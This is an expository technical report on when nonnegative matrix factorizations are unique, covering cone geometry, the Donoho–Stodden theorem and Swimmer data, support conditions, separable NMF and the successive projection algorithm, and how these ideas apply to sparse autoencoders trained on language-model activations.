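# When Nonnegativity Makes Matrix Factorizations Unique, and Whether It Does So for Sparse Autoencoders

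## What makes a matrix factorization identifiable, and why are most not?

A matrix factorization writes a table of data as the product of two other tables, called factors. Atmospheric chemists use it to work out which sources produced a set of air samples, and text analysts use it to find topics in documents. More recently, researchers have applied a version of it to the internal activity of neural networks. In each case, people hope that the columns of a factor correspond to something real, such as the exhaust of a certain kind of engine or the vocabulary of a certain subject. That hope depends in part on whether the factorization is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated constraints allow only one answer. Without constraints, a factorization with more than one component is never identifiable.

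Put n data points, each a list of m numbers, side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The model is X = WH. The matrix W has m rows and r columns; it is the dictionary, and its columns w₁, …, wᵣ are the atoms. The matrix H has r rows and n columns, and its columns are the codes. Multiplied out, data point j is

xⱼ = H₁ⱼw₁ + H₂ⱼw₂ + … + Hᵣⱼwᵣ,

a weighted sum of atoms. In a topic model xⱼ holds the word counts of document j, an atom holds the typical word frequencies of one topic, and the code gives the amount of each topic in the document.

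### The matrix in the middle

Take any invertible r by r matrix B. Since BB⁻¹ is the identity matrix I,

X = WH = W(BB⁻¹)H = (WB)(B⁻¹H).

For any invertible r × r matrix B, the dictionary WB and codes B⁻¹H reproduce X exactly, just as W and H do. More data alone does not remove this ambiguity, because the same B⁻¹ can be applied to every new code. The ambiguity also goes well beyond rescaling the atoms, which accounts for only r of the r² free entries in B.

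Some choices of B are harmless. A permutation matrix only reorders the atoms, and a diagonal matrix rescales each atom and its code by inverse factors. Practitioners usually remove the scale ambiguity by fixing the length of every atom.

Other choices of B rotate or mix the atoms, which changes what the factorization means. With two atoms, let B = [[1,1],[0,1]], where each inner bracket is a row. The new atoms are w₁ and w₁ + w₂. The first row of H becomes the old first row minus the old second, and the second row stays the same. The fit is still perfect, but the second atom is now a blend of the original two. The new first code is negative for any data point that uses more of w₂ than of w₁, so requiring nonnegative codes rules out this B if the data contain such a point.

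Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) give an example of mixing in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, where they compare the five topics that each of two methods extracted from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a classic topic model with no known identifiability guarantee, combined a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas into a single topic, and scattered words about the 1998 White House scandal over several. AnchorFree, which is guaranteed to be identifiable under mild conditions, kept the stories separate. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how much identifiability reduces it.

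The formal definition ignores harmless differences in order and scale. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, calls a solution (W, H) essentially unique if every other solution has the same atoms in some order, each multiplied by a nonzero number, with the matching row of H divided by that number. A solution here is always relative to a given set of constraints and a given criterion. Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can be identifiable under one criterion and not under another.

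### How nonnegativity came in

Eliminating B requires a constraint on the factors. The singular value decomposition, the standard way of approximating a matrix by one of lower rank, requires the atoms to be mutually orthogonal, and the rows of the codes to be mutually orthogonal too. If its components all differ in strength, they are unique except for their signs. But the components contain negative numbers, and Sapper et al. (2025), in *Positive matrix factorization of large error-weighted mass spectrometry datasets*, observe that chemists tracing air pollution find these hard to interpret as concentrations, which can't be negative.

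One remedy for non-uniqueness is to keep both factors nonnegative. This goes back to *Positive matrix factorization* (Paatero and Tapper, 1994), which presented a new variant of factor analysis that also weights each measurement by its estimated error. According to Fu and colleagues, Paatero's group conjectured in 1994 that the method worked well because its answer was unique under realistic conditions.

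Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made the idea famous in a 1999 *Nature* article. They factored a matrix whose columns were photographs of faces into two nonnegative factors, and the atoms were recognisable parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and mouths. Principal component analysis, a close relative of the singular value decomposition, gives ghostly whole faces that add and cancel, whereas nonnegative atoms can only add. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 13,232 face images with 49 atoms and also obtained parts.

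In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden complained that no one had asked two basic questions: under what assumptions is the factorization unique, and under what assumptions is it correct? They then proved the first theorem to give such assumptions, for nonnegative image data.

### Kinds of factorization

A factorization is exact if X = WH, and approximate if W and H only make the difference X − WH small, usually in the sum of its squared entries. Most uniqueness theorems concern the exact case, but real data are noisy. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) shows that if the noiseless matrix has a unique nonnegative factorization, then for any tolerance there is a noise level below which the best least-squares factors stay within that tolerance of the true ones. The theorem gives no value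 for that noise level.

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of W and H to be nonnegative. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) describes semi-nonnegative factorization, or semi-NMF, as constraining only one of the two. In this report the constrained matrix is always H, so the atoms may have entries of either sign. A code is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Sparsity and nonnegativity are different constraints, since a sparse code may have negative entries and a nonnegative code may have no zeros.

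The rank of X is its number of linearly independent columns, which is also the smallest number of atoms in an unconstrained exact factorization. The nonnegative rank is the smallest number of atoms in an exact NMF, and it can be larger than the rank. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data have dimensions (r > m).

Laurberg and colleagues show that if r equals the rank of X, the matrix B accounts for all of the ambiguity. Every dictionary that fits exactly is then a basis of the space spanned by the data, and any two such bases are related by multiplication by some B. The argument fails when r exceeds the rank. Their counterexample is the matrix R with rows (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0), (0,1,0,1) and (0,0,1,1), which has rank 3 because its outer two rows have the same sum as its inner two. R has two NMFs with four atoms, R times I and I times R. No B turns the dictionary R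 into the dictionary I, because any product with the singular matrix R is singular, whereas the identity matrix I is invertible.

In *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) sort all failures of uniqueness into three cases: the rival dictionaries span the same subspace, they span different subspaces, or rivals of both kinds exist. Overcomplete dictionaries always have r above the rank. For any such dictionary W, some nonzero vector v also satisfies Wv = 0. Adding v to a code doesn't change the data it produces, so the codes can be undetermined even when W is known in advance.

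### Cones

The constraint of nonnegativity has a picture. Draw two axes on a sheet of paper. The upper right quarter, where neither coordinate is negative, is the nonnegative orthant of the plane. Its facets, the boundary pieces on which one coordinate is zero, are the two half-axes. Now draw two arrows from the origin into that quarter, and shade the wedge between them. The wedge is the conical hull of the arrows, the set of all their combinations with nonnegative weights. As the arrows point in different directions they are linearly independent, and this makes the wedge a simplicial cone. (Some authors, Donoho and Stodden among them, use that term without requiring independence.)

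If the arrows are the atoms, then nonnegative codes put every data point inside the wedge, and a nonnegative dictionary keeps the wedge inside the quarter. An exact NMF is thus a cone squeezed between two others:

cone(X) ⊆ cone(W) ⊆ nonnegative orthant.

The three-dimensional case is easier to draw on the plane where the coordinates sum to one. There, the orthant becomes a triangle and its facets become the three sides. Rescaling each data point to lie on this plane makes it a dot in the triangle. A three-atom NMF is a second triangle that encloses all the dots and stays inside the first. In *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, Gillis (2012) uses nested shapes like these to connect factorization with an older problem in computational geometry. If there is room between the dots and the outer triangle, the second triangle can usually move, and each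 valid position gives another factorization.

We can express this picture algebraically using the dual cone. The dual of a cone C is the set of vectors whose inner product with every vector in C is nonnegative, which means they are at an angle of 90 degrees or less to everything in C. A narrower cone has a wider dual. In the plane, for example, the dual of a 40-degree wedge is a 140-degree wedge. The orthant is its own dual.

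The matrices B that keep both factors nonnegative can be described exactly using dual cones. The new codes B⁻¹H are nonnegative exactly when each row of B⁻¹ lies in the dual of the cone spanned by the codes. The new dictionary WB is nonnegative exactly when each column of B lies in the dual of the cone spanned by the rows of W. The more widely the codes spread, the wider their cone and the narrower its dual, which leaves fewer choices for B⁻¹.

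### The smallest example

The matrix X = [[2,1],[1,2]] can be factored as XI or as IX, where I is the identity matrix. Both are exact NMFs with two atoms.

Suppose the rows are two pollutants and the columns are two days. In the first factorization, the atoms are (2,1) and (1,2) and the codes are the identity. One factory emits the pollutants in the ratio two to one and runs only on the first day, while another emits them in the ratio one to two and runs only on the second. In the second factorization, the atoms are (1,0) and (0,1), so each factory emits a single pollutant, and both run on both days. An inspector looking for the source of the second pollutant would identify both factories under the first factorization but only one under the second, and could not tell from the data which is right because both factorizations reproduce it exactly.

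The matrix B = X⁻¹ = ⅓[[2,−1],[−1,2]] converts the first dictionary into the second. B has negative entries and does more than reorder or rescale the atoms, yet WB and B⁻¹H are both nonnegative. The two factorizations are the ends of a continuum. For any t from 0 to ½, the atoms (1,t) and (t,1) span a wedge that contains both data points and stays in the nonnegative orthant. For example, t = ¼ gives a third factorization of the same air data, in which the first day's code is (28/15, 8/15).

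The data rays lie about 27 degrees from the axes, and the edges of the wedge can sit anywhere in the gap. If the matrix were [[2,0],[0,1]], the data would lie on the axes, leaving no gap. Gillis notes that among three by three matrices of rank three, only reordered and rescaled copies of the identity have a unique exact NMF, because any other such matrix M factors as both M times I and I times M. Larger collections of data can have unique factorizations in more cases, but nonnegativity alone does not guarantee uniqueness.

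### Unique and real

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on what the factorization is for. Laurberg and colleagues distinguish a user who believes that W and H have physical meaning from one who only wants a model that captures the part of interest. The second user, who might be compressing images, can use any of several equivalent dictionaries. Non-uniqueness is a problem for the first user because, if two dictionaries fit equally well and satisfy the same constraints, the fit provides equal evidence for an atom in one and its rival in the other. Calling a part "real" on the basis of a factorization therefore requires either uniqueness or outside evidence that picks out one dictionary.

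Even a unique factorization may not recover the factors that produced the data. The singular value decomposition is usually unique up to sign, but this doesn't show that sources of pollution are orthogonal. Similarly, the matrix [[2,0],[0,1]] has exactly one NMF with two atoms, whatever process produced its numbers. An identifiability theorem guarantees that a method recovers the original factors only if the data arose as WH, with the right number of atoms and factors that meet certain conditions. Real data may not satisfy these assumptions. In photographs, for example, a dog standing in front of a man hides part of him, so the two images do not add.

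### Sparse autoencoders

Neural networks raise all of these difficulties together. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of a word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active units. The version in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical. Its encoder subtracts an offset from the activation vector, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias. A ReLU then sets negative results to zero, and a TopK step keeps at most the 64 largest values. The decoder multiplies this code by a matrix of unit-length atoms and adds the offset back. There are four times as many atoms as activation dimensions. Variants listed in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) replace the plain ReLU with a threshold, or limit the total number of active units across a batch of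 inputs instead of for each input. TopK alone can keep negative values, so *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies a ReLU first.

In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder is W and the encoder's outputs are the columns of H. The codes are nonnegative and sparse, the atoms may have either sign, the dictionary is overcomplete, and the fit is approximate. Apart from the offset, this is a sparse, overcomplete semi-NMF restricted to codes that a simple encoder can compute. It has the same harmless ambiguities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the atoms is arbitrary and that an atom can grow if its code shrinks. Requiring atoms to have unit length removes the scaling ambiguity.

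Sparse coding generally has no unique solution unless the dictionary meets certain conditions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet them. Good test scores do not settle this question. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's true features are usually unknown. They also cite experiments in which SAEs whose atoms barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

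Uniqueness therefore has to be considered separately in two cases. When both factors are nonnegative, the cone generated by the atoms must contain the data and stay inside the nonnegative orthant, and the question is how widely the data must spread before only one cone satisfies both conditions. In an SAE, only the codes are nonnegative, so the cone can extend outside the orthant. As Donoho and Stodden observed, any larger cone then also contains the data, so a unique dictionary would require some constraint beyond nonnegative codes.

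## When do nonnegative data admit only one factorization?

An exact NMF with r atoms is unique if only one cone with r generators fits between the data and the nonnegative orthant. Donoho and Stodden posed the problem in this form in 2003. According to *Non-negative matrix factorization*, by Brie, Gillis and Moussaoui, an older geometric theorem already gave a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness, but it offers no numerical way to check a given matrix. Donoho and Stodden described a kind of data that leaves only one cone and that a user could recognise.

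### Data without zeros

Suppose first that there are as many atoms as coordinates (r = m), and that every entry of X is at least some ε > 0. The orthant, generated by the coordinate vectors e₁, …, eₘ, is then a valid cone and corresponds to the factorization X = IX. Donoho and Stodden shrink this cone slightly towards the diagonal by replacing each eⱼ with eⱼ + δ1, where 1 is the all-ones vector and δ > 0 is small.

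To see that a data point x stays inside the smaller cone, write it as a combination of the new atoms with weights a₁, …, aₘ. If T is the sum of the entries of x, adding up the coordinates shows that the weights sum to T/(1 + mδ), and so

aₖ = xₖ − δT/(1 + mδ).

No weight is negative as long as δ ≤ ε/T. Taking T to be the largest column sum in X gives a δ that works for all the data, and every smaller δ gives another valid cone. Strictly positive data therefore have infinitely many factorizations when r = m. (The paper asks only that δ be less than ε, which is enough if the entries of each data point sum to at most one, but not in general.)

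The conclusion does not carry over to fewer atoms than coordinates. Laurberg and colleagues take codes of the form

H = [[α,1,1,α,0,0], [1,α,0,0,α,1], [0,0,α,1,1,α]]

and let W be the transpose of H. With α = 0.3, the product X = WH is a 6 by 6 matrix of rank 3 whose smallest entry is 0.09, and yet its NMF with three atoms is unique. The zeros are in the factors. Because the codes contain zeros, data points lie on the faces of the atoms' cone, so the cone can't simply shrink. Because the atoms contain zeros, they lie on the boundary of the orthant, so the cone can't simply grow either. As Brie and colleagues put it, zeros in the data are neither necessary nor sufficient for uniqueness.

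### The round-cone lemma

If the data include a point on every axis, the orthant is obviously the only cone that fits when r = m. Donoho and Stodden showed that the data can fall well short of the axes and still leave no alternative. Their example is the round cone

C = {x : 1ᵀx ≥ √(m−1) ‖x‖},

where 1ᵀx is the sum of the entries of x and ‖x‖ is its length. C consists of all vectors within a fixed angle of the diagonal, and it touches each facet of the orthant along a single ray. In three dimensions the angle is about 35 degrees. In the triangle picture, C becomes the inscribed circle, which covers about 60 percent of the triangle's area.

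By the lemma, the orthant is the only simplicial cone that contains C and lies inside the orthant. The proof uses the dual cones, where the orthant is the inner cone instead of the outer one.

1. The dual of a round cone with angle θ is the round cone around the same axis with angle 90° − θ. For C, cos θ = √((m−1)/m), so sin θ = 1/√m. The dual is therefore C* = {ξ : 1ᵀξ ≥ ‖ξ‖}.
2. Let Γ be any simplicial cone with C ⊆ Γ ⊆ orthant. As duality reverses inclusion (a narrower cone has a wider dual) and the orthant is its own dual, orthant ⊆ Γ* ⊆ C*. Γ contains the solid cone C, so it has m independent generators, and Γ* has m as well.
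3. Each coordinate vector eⱼ lies on the boundary of C*, because the sum of its entries and its length are both 1.
4. Every boundary ray of C* is extreme, meaning that no two vectors of C* with different directions add up to a vector on it. If ξ = a + b with a and b in C*, then 1ᵀξ = 1ᵀa + 1ᵀb ≥ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ ≥ ‖ξ‖. On the boundary 1ᵀξ = ‖ξ‖, so all of these are equal, and ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ = ‖a + b‖ only if a and b point the same way.
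5. Since eⱼ lies in Γ*, it is a nonnegative combination of the generators of Γ*, and these all lie in C*. By step 4, the combination can use only generators that point along eⱼ. So Γ* has a generator on each of the m axes, which accounts for all m of them. Hence Γ* is the orthant, and taking duals once more shows that Γ is too.

So if r = m and the conical hull of the data contains C, then X = IX is the only exact NMF. This result alone is of little use for finding parts, because it makes every pixel its own atom. It matters because the later sufficiently scattered condition is based on the same round cone and also covers dictionaries with fewer atoms than pixels.

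### Images made of movable parts

For a setting with real parts, Donoho and Stodden imagined a figure with P parts, each of which can take A positions, or articulations. They called a collection of such images a separable factorial articulation family if it obeys three rules:

1. Every image is a nonnegative combination of r = PA atoms, one for each part in each position (the generative model).
2. Every atom has a private pixel, which is bright in that atom and dark in all the others (separability, an assumption that also makes fast algorithms possible).
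3. The collection contains all Aᴾ combinations of positions (complete factorial sampling).

Their theorem states that, for such a family, only one cone with r generators contains the data and lies inside both the orthant and the space spanned by the true atoms. They concluded that any exact NMF with r atoms must recover the parts.

The key step in the proof uses the facets of the orthant's slice within the span of the atoms. The private pixels make this slice a simplicial cone with r facets, one for each atom, on which that atom's code is zero. If a facet holds r − 1 linearly independent data points, its perpendicular direction is an extreme ray of the dual of the data's cone. The argument from the round-cone lemma then applies again. With three atoms, two separate dots on each side of the triangle are enough to stop any side from moving inwards. Donoho and Stodden argue that complete sampling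 puts r − 1 independent points on every facet.

The data do not contain as many independent images as the proof needs. In every image each part occupies exactly one position, so the A codes for one part have the same sum as the A codes for any other, which lowers the rank of the data. The proof needs 15 independent images on each facet for Donoho and Stodden's own test images, which have 16 atoms, but *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013) gives their rank as only 13.

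The theorem itself can fail when each part has only two positions. Pan and Doshi-Velez give a counterexample with two such parts and therefore restate the theorem for three or more positions per part. Apart from the order of its rows, their counterexample is the matrix R that Laurberg and colleagues factored as both RI and IR.

In that case a counting argument can replace the faulty step. With four limbs and four positions each, restricting the data to the 16 private pixels leaves the 16 by 256 matrix of codes, which has four ones in each column and 1,024 in total. Nothing cancels in an NMF, so an atom can contribute only where this matrix has a one. An atom with k limb positions can therefore appear only in images that show all k, and it covers at most 64 ones if k = 1, 32 if k = 2, 12 if k = 3 and 4 if k = 4. Sixteen atoms can cover all 1,024 ones only if each contains a single limb position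 and appears in all 64 images with that position. This fixes the codes up to order and scale. In the counterexample, an atom covers two ones whether it contains one position or two, so the count does not rule out the second factorization.

### Swimmer

Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on Swimmer, a synthetic data set of 256 images of a stick figure, each 32 by 32 pixels. The figure has a fixed torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each, and each limb can take four positions. They ran Lee and Seung's published code on the images. The 16 atoms it returned matched the 16 limb positions well, except that traces of the torso appeared in several of the atoms.

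The torso violates the rules because it has only one position and the generative model has no separate atom for it. Every image contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so the torso's brightness can be divided among the limb atoms. If every position of the first limb includes the torso at brightness s₁, every position of the second at s₂, and so on, the fit is exact whenever s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1. Pan and Doshi-Velez describe this kind of infinite family of factorizations and note that the factorization is unique without the constant region.

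The torso, which Donoho and Stodden considered of little importance, exposes a gap in their conclusion. If the torso counts as part of the left arm in all four of the arm's positions, the images obey all three rules. The theorem then holds within the span of those 16 atoms, but attaching the torso to the right arm instead gives another exact NMF with a different span. So complete sampling and private pixels make the codes unique, but they make the whole atoms unique only if no pixel is bright in every position of some part.

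Adding an atom for the torso doesn't stop NMF from spreading the torso across the limbs. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) used a 13-by-13-pixel version of Swimmer and found that NMF returned 16 limbs that shared the torso, whether it had 16 or 17 atoms. The paper gives the nonnegative rank as 17, but sharing the torso produces an exact fit with 16 atoms, which matches the rank given in the 2013 paper.

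### Where the zeros must be

The torso is an instance of a more general obstacle. The support of an atom is the set of pixels where it is nonzero, and the support of a code row is the set of data points that use the corresponding atom. Suppose every data point that uses atom 1 also uses atom 2, so that the support of the code row h₁ lies inside that of h₂. Then for a small enough α > 0, the row h₂ − αh₁ has no negative entry, and

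w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = (w₁ + αw₂)h₁ + w₂(h₂ − αh₁).

The right-hand side is another exact NMF, in which the first atom has absorbed some of the second. For example, if beards appear only in photographs that also show glasses, NMF can't determine whether the beard atom should include a faint pair of glasses. The same exchange works with the factors reversed if one atom's support lies inside another's. An NMF can therefore be unique only if no atom's support contains another atom's and no code row's support contains another row's.

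Several groups arrived at this condition in different forms. Moussaoui, Brie and Idier (2005) proved in *Non-negative Source Separation* that for two atoms it is sufficient as well as necessary. For more atoms, their printed condition requires a sample in which one source is absent and all the others are present. This is too strong, because the 3 by 3 identity matrix has a unique NMF but no such sample. Brie and colleagues later stated the condition pair by pair. Laurberg and colleagues call a set of vectors with the required zeros "boundary close". Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014) took the same geometric approach to uniqueness in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, and Huang (2016) states the condition in terms of supports in *Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization*.

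Every atom and every code row must therefore contain at least one zero, since a full support contains all the others. Many applications don't meet this condition. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos point out in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) that the spectral signatures of materials in remote sensing are always dense. Nonnegativity alone can't identify such atoms, however many pixels the sensor records.

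### Why the supports do not settle it

With three or more atoms, the support condition is not sufficient. Laurberg and colleagues give the example

M = [[0,1,1], [1,0,1], [1,1,0]].

Each row and each column of M is zero in a different place, so no support contains another. No support contains another in the identity matrix either. Yet M has two factorizations, MI and IM. In the triangle picture, the data are three dots at the midpoints of the sides. The only triangles within the outer one that contain all three dots are the outer triangle itself and the smaller one that joins the dots. Adding the data point (3,1,1), which lies outside the smaller triangle, makes the factorization unique. Because this point has no zeros, adding it doesn't change which supports contain which.

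*Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory* (2019) studies which zero patterns allow a local form of uniqueness called rigidity, in which no small change to the factors, apart from rescaling, gives another exact NMF. For 6 by 5 matrices with four atoms and 13 zeros in the factors, 26 patterns meet two necessary conditions for rigidity. One fails a third condition, and Huanhuan Chen's master's thesis constructs entries that make the factorization rigid for each of the other 25.

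Uniqueness can also depend on the values of the nonzero entries, so the positions of the zeros aren't always enough to determine it. In the 6 by 6 example with W equal to the transpose of H, the zeros stay in the same places for every α strictly between 0 and 1, but Huang shows that the NMF is unique if α is below ½ and not unique otherwise. The second factorization replaces W and H with WB and BH, where B = ⅓[[−1,2,2],[2,−1,2],[2,2,−1]] is its own inverse. Applying B to the first code (α,1,0) gives ⅓(2−α, 2α−1, 2α+2), whose middle entry is negative exactly when α < ½. As α increases, the codes move along the sides of the triangle from the corners towards the midpoints, and at ½ they are no longer spread widely enough to rule out this second factorization.

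## What if every part appears alone somewhere in the data?

Uniqueness is much easier to establish when the codes are separable, meaning that for each atom, some data point uses that atom and no other. In a satellite image of farmland, one pixel might show only soil, another only wheat and a third only water, while the remaining pixels mix them. Remote-sensing researchers call this the pure-pixel assumption. *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* (Pan, Leplat and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from other fields, such as a sound recording in which each source has a moment when it alone is active.

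Donoho and Stodden's private pixels impose the same condition, separability, on the dictionary instead of the codes. Transposing X = WH swaps the two factors, giving Xᵀ = HᵀWᵀ, so any result about pure data points also applies to private pixels. For text, *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) distinguishes pure documents, which discuss a single topic, from pure words, which appear in only one topic.

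### Atoms as corners

Nonnegative codes put every data point inside cone(W). If the codes are separable, each atom is a rescaled data point, so cone(W) lies inside cone(X) and the two cones are equal. If the atoms are also linearly independent, they generate exactly the extreme rays of this cone, the rays that are not sums of vectors pointing in other directions. Factoring X therefore means finding the extreme rays of cone(X) and then solving linear equations for the codes.

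This argument doesn't depend on the signs of the atoms. Gillis and Vavasis point out that W can be any matrix of full rank, so pure data points identify the dictionary in a semi-NMF too. These points supply the constraint that is missing when the only requirement is that the codes be nonnegative.

But separability does not make every exact NMF unique. In the pollution example, the factorization XI makes each day a pure example of one factory, while IX makes neither day pure. Any other factorization's cone must also contain the data, so the separable factorization has the smallest cone. Assuming separability means choosing that cone, which is right only if the pure examples exist. Noiseless data can refute this assumption but not confirm it. If the data's cone has more than r extreme rays, a factorization with r atoms can't have separable codes. But the two days of air data have two extreme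 rays whichever factories produced them, so having only two doesn't show that either day is pure.

When the data are nonnegative, we can divide each data point and each atom by the sum of its entries. The entries of each code then sum to one, and the extreme rays become the corners of a flat shape, the convex hull of the atoms. In the triangle picture, three of the dots are the atoms, and all the other dots lie in the triangle they form.

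### Testing one point at a time

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gave the first algorithm that provably finds a separable factorization in time polynomial in m, n and r. NMF without separability is NP-hard, and even with it, trying every set of r columns would take time of order nʳ. Their algorithm instead tests each normalised data point xⱼ separately. It ignores exact copies of xⱼ and looks for nonnegative weights, summing to one, that make xⱼ a weighted average of the remaining points. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time. If no such weights exist, Arora and colleagues call the point a loner.

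The loners are exactly the atoms. A point that mixes several atoms is an average of the pure points, so it can't be a loner. A pure point is a loner unless its atom is an average of the other atoms. Such an atom is redundant, and deleting it leaves a separable factorization with fewer atoms.

Noise makes this test unreliable because it can push a mixture slightly outside the hull. Arora and colleagues therefore ignore points very close to the one being tested and check whether it lies clearly outside the hull of the rest. They then group points that pass the test and are near one another. Their guarantee measures distance as the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. Let α be the smallest distance from an atom to the hull of the others, and let the noise move each point by less than ε. If 20ε/α + 13ε < α, the algorithm returns a factorization that fits each point to within 10ε/α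 + 7ε. When each point's entries sum to one and α = 0.1, the guarantee requires ε to be below about 0.0005.

### The successive projection algorithm

Running n linear programs, each with about n variables, is slow for an image with a million pixels. The successive projection algorithm (SPA), which Araújo and colleagues introduced in chemistry in 2001, avoids them. It selects the longest column of the data, subtracts each column's component in that direction, and repeats until it has selected r columns.

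In this example, the data columns are the atoms a = (2,2,0), b = (2,0,1) and c = (0,1,1), and two mixtures, d = ½(a + b) and e = ½(b + c). The table gives the squared length of each column before each selection.

| Data point | Coordinates | Start | After removing a | After removing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| b | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| c | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
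| d | (2, 1, ½) | 5.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| e | (1, ½, 1) | 2.25 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

SPA selects a first, then removes its direction from the other columns. For b, this means subtracting ½a, because the inner product of a and b is 4 and the squared length of a is 8. The remainder of b is (1,−1,1). The remainder of the mixture d is half of that, and the remainder of e is the average of those of b and c. The remainder of b is the longest, so SPA selects b next. After the second projection, c is the longest column, and removing its direction leaves every column zero. Taking the three longest columns at the start would give a, d and b, which is wrong because d is a mixture.

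Gillis and Vavasis prove that this works for noiseless separable data with independent atoms, provided the entries of each code sum to at most one. An average of different vectors is shorter than the longest of them, so the longest column must be an atom. Projection is linear, so it changes the atoms but not the codes. It sends the selected atom to zero and leaves the others independent, so the same argument applies at the next step.

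The condition on the codes matters in practice. If d were twice as bright, it would be (4,2,1), with squared length 21, and SPA would select it first. For nonnegative data, dividing each column by its sum removes this problem. When atoms have mixed signs, column sums may be zero or negative, so the user must instead divide by another linear function that is positive on all the data.

SPA takes about 6mnr arithmetic operations. Unlike the linear programs, it needs no estimate of the noise level. But it can extract at most as many atoms as the rank of W, so it can't recover a whole overcomplete dictionary.

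### How much noise it tolerates

Suppose noise moves each data point by at most ε. Let L be the length of the longest atom and σ the smallest singular value of W, which is the shortest length Wv can have when v has length one. When the atoms are nearly linearly dependent, σ is small and the ratio κ = L/σ is large. Gillis and Vavasis proved that, for some constants c and C, if ε is at most cσ/(√r κ²), then SPA recovers every atom to within Cκ²ε.

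*Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* (Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues, 2024) restates this theorem with explicit constants. The error is at most (1 + 80κ²)ε, provided that ε is at most σ/(1 + 80κ²) times the smaller of ¼ and 1/(2√(r−1)). In the example above, σ is about 1.17 and κ² about 5.9, so the theorem applies only to noise below about 0.0006, and the error can be up to about 470 times the noise. These bounds are very cautious for this example because a general theorem also has to cover much worse arrangements of points. Here the lengths of a and d are 2.83 and 2.29, so noise of up to 0.26 couldn't change the first selection.

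Some dependence on σ is unavoidable. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) gives the example W = σI, where noise of size σ can turn every pure data point into zero.

It was unclear for a decade whether the factor κ² was also unavoidable for SPA. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, proved that it is for three or more atoms. In their example, the second and third atoms differ mainly along the direction of the first. Once SPA has removed that direction, their remainders are (½,−δ) and (½,δ), with δ small. The points between the remainders are almost as far from the origin as the remainders are, so noise ε can make SPA select a point about ε/δ away from the correct one. Restoring the missing direction magnifies this error by another factor of order 1/δ. Since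 κ is also of order 1/δ, the total error is of order κ²ε. The first atom that SPA returns is more reliable than the later ones because SPA selects it before any projection. Barbarino and Gillis show that its error is at most 33κε when ε ≤ σ/(8κ). With only two atoms, the error in the second is also of order κε.

Jin and colleagues proposed a stronger bound, in which the second-smallest singular value replaces σ. Barbarino and Gillis refute it with a counterexample that has atoms (0,1) and (0,0) and data points (0,1), (ε,1) and (0,0). SPA selects (ε,1) and then (0,1), because the atom at the origin has zero length. The error is at least 1 however small ε is, although the proposed bound would limit it to a constant multiple of ε.

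### Repairing the geometry first

Since the conditioning of the atoms determines the error, several methods improve it before selecting any points. One fits the smallest origin-centred ellipsoid around the data, transforms the data so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball, and then runs SPA. According to Barbarino and Gillis, this version allows noise of order σ/r^1.5 and reduces the error to order κε. *Robustness Analysis of Preconditioned Successive Projection Algorithm* (2015) gives an explicit threshold for preconditioned SPA, allowing the largest singular value of the whole noise matrix to be up to σ/(1225√r). Another method takes less computation. It runs SPA twice, using the atoms from the first run to undo the skew of the data. This also has an error of order κε, but it doesn't improve the guaranteed noise threshold. Barbarino and Gillis prove that the worst-case error of both methods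 is at least of order κε.

If the entries of each code sum to exactly one, moving the origin can also help. Barbarino and Gillis subtract the average data point and add a constant extra coordinate, which often moves the atoms further from linear dependence. They tested this with ten atoms and the 45 midpoints between pairs of atoms, pushing every midpoint outwards. In 40 dimensions, plain SPA recovered all the atoms in all 30 trials up to a noise level of 0.18. Running SPA twice raised the limit to 0.38, and shifting the data before both runs raised it to 0.42. In nine dimensions, where plain SPA can't extract ten atoms, running SPA twice on shifted data had a limit of 0.30. The repairs made no difference with ordinary random noise and well-conditioned atoms, where every variant failed at the same level, 0.14.

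Minimum-volume factorization, which looks for the atoms that span the smallest volume while fitting the data, does not need pure points but can use them. For separable data, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) proves a noise threshold of order σ/r^1.5, better than SPA's when κ² is larger than r. Preconditioned SPA still does better in the same comparison.

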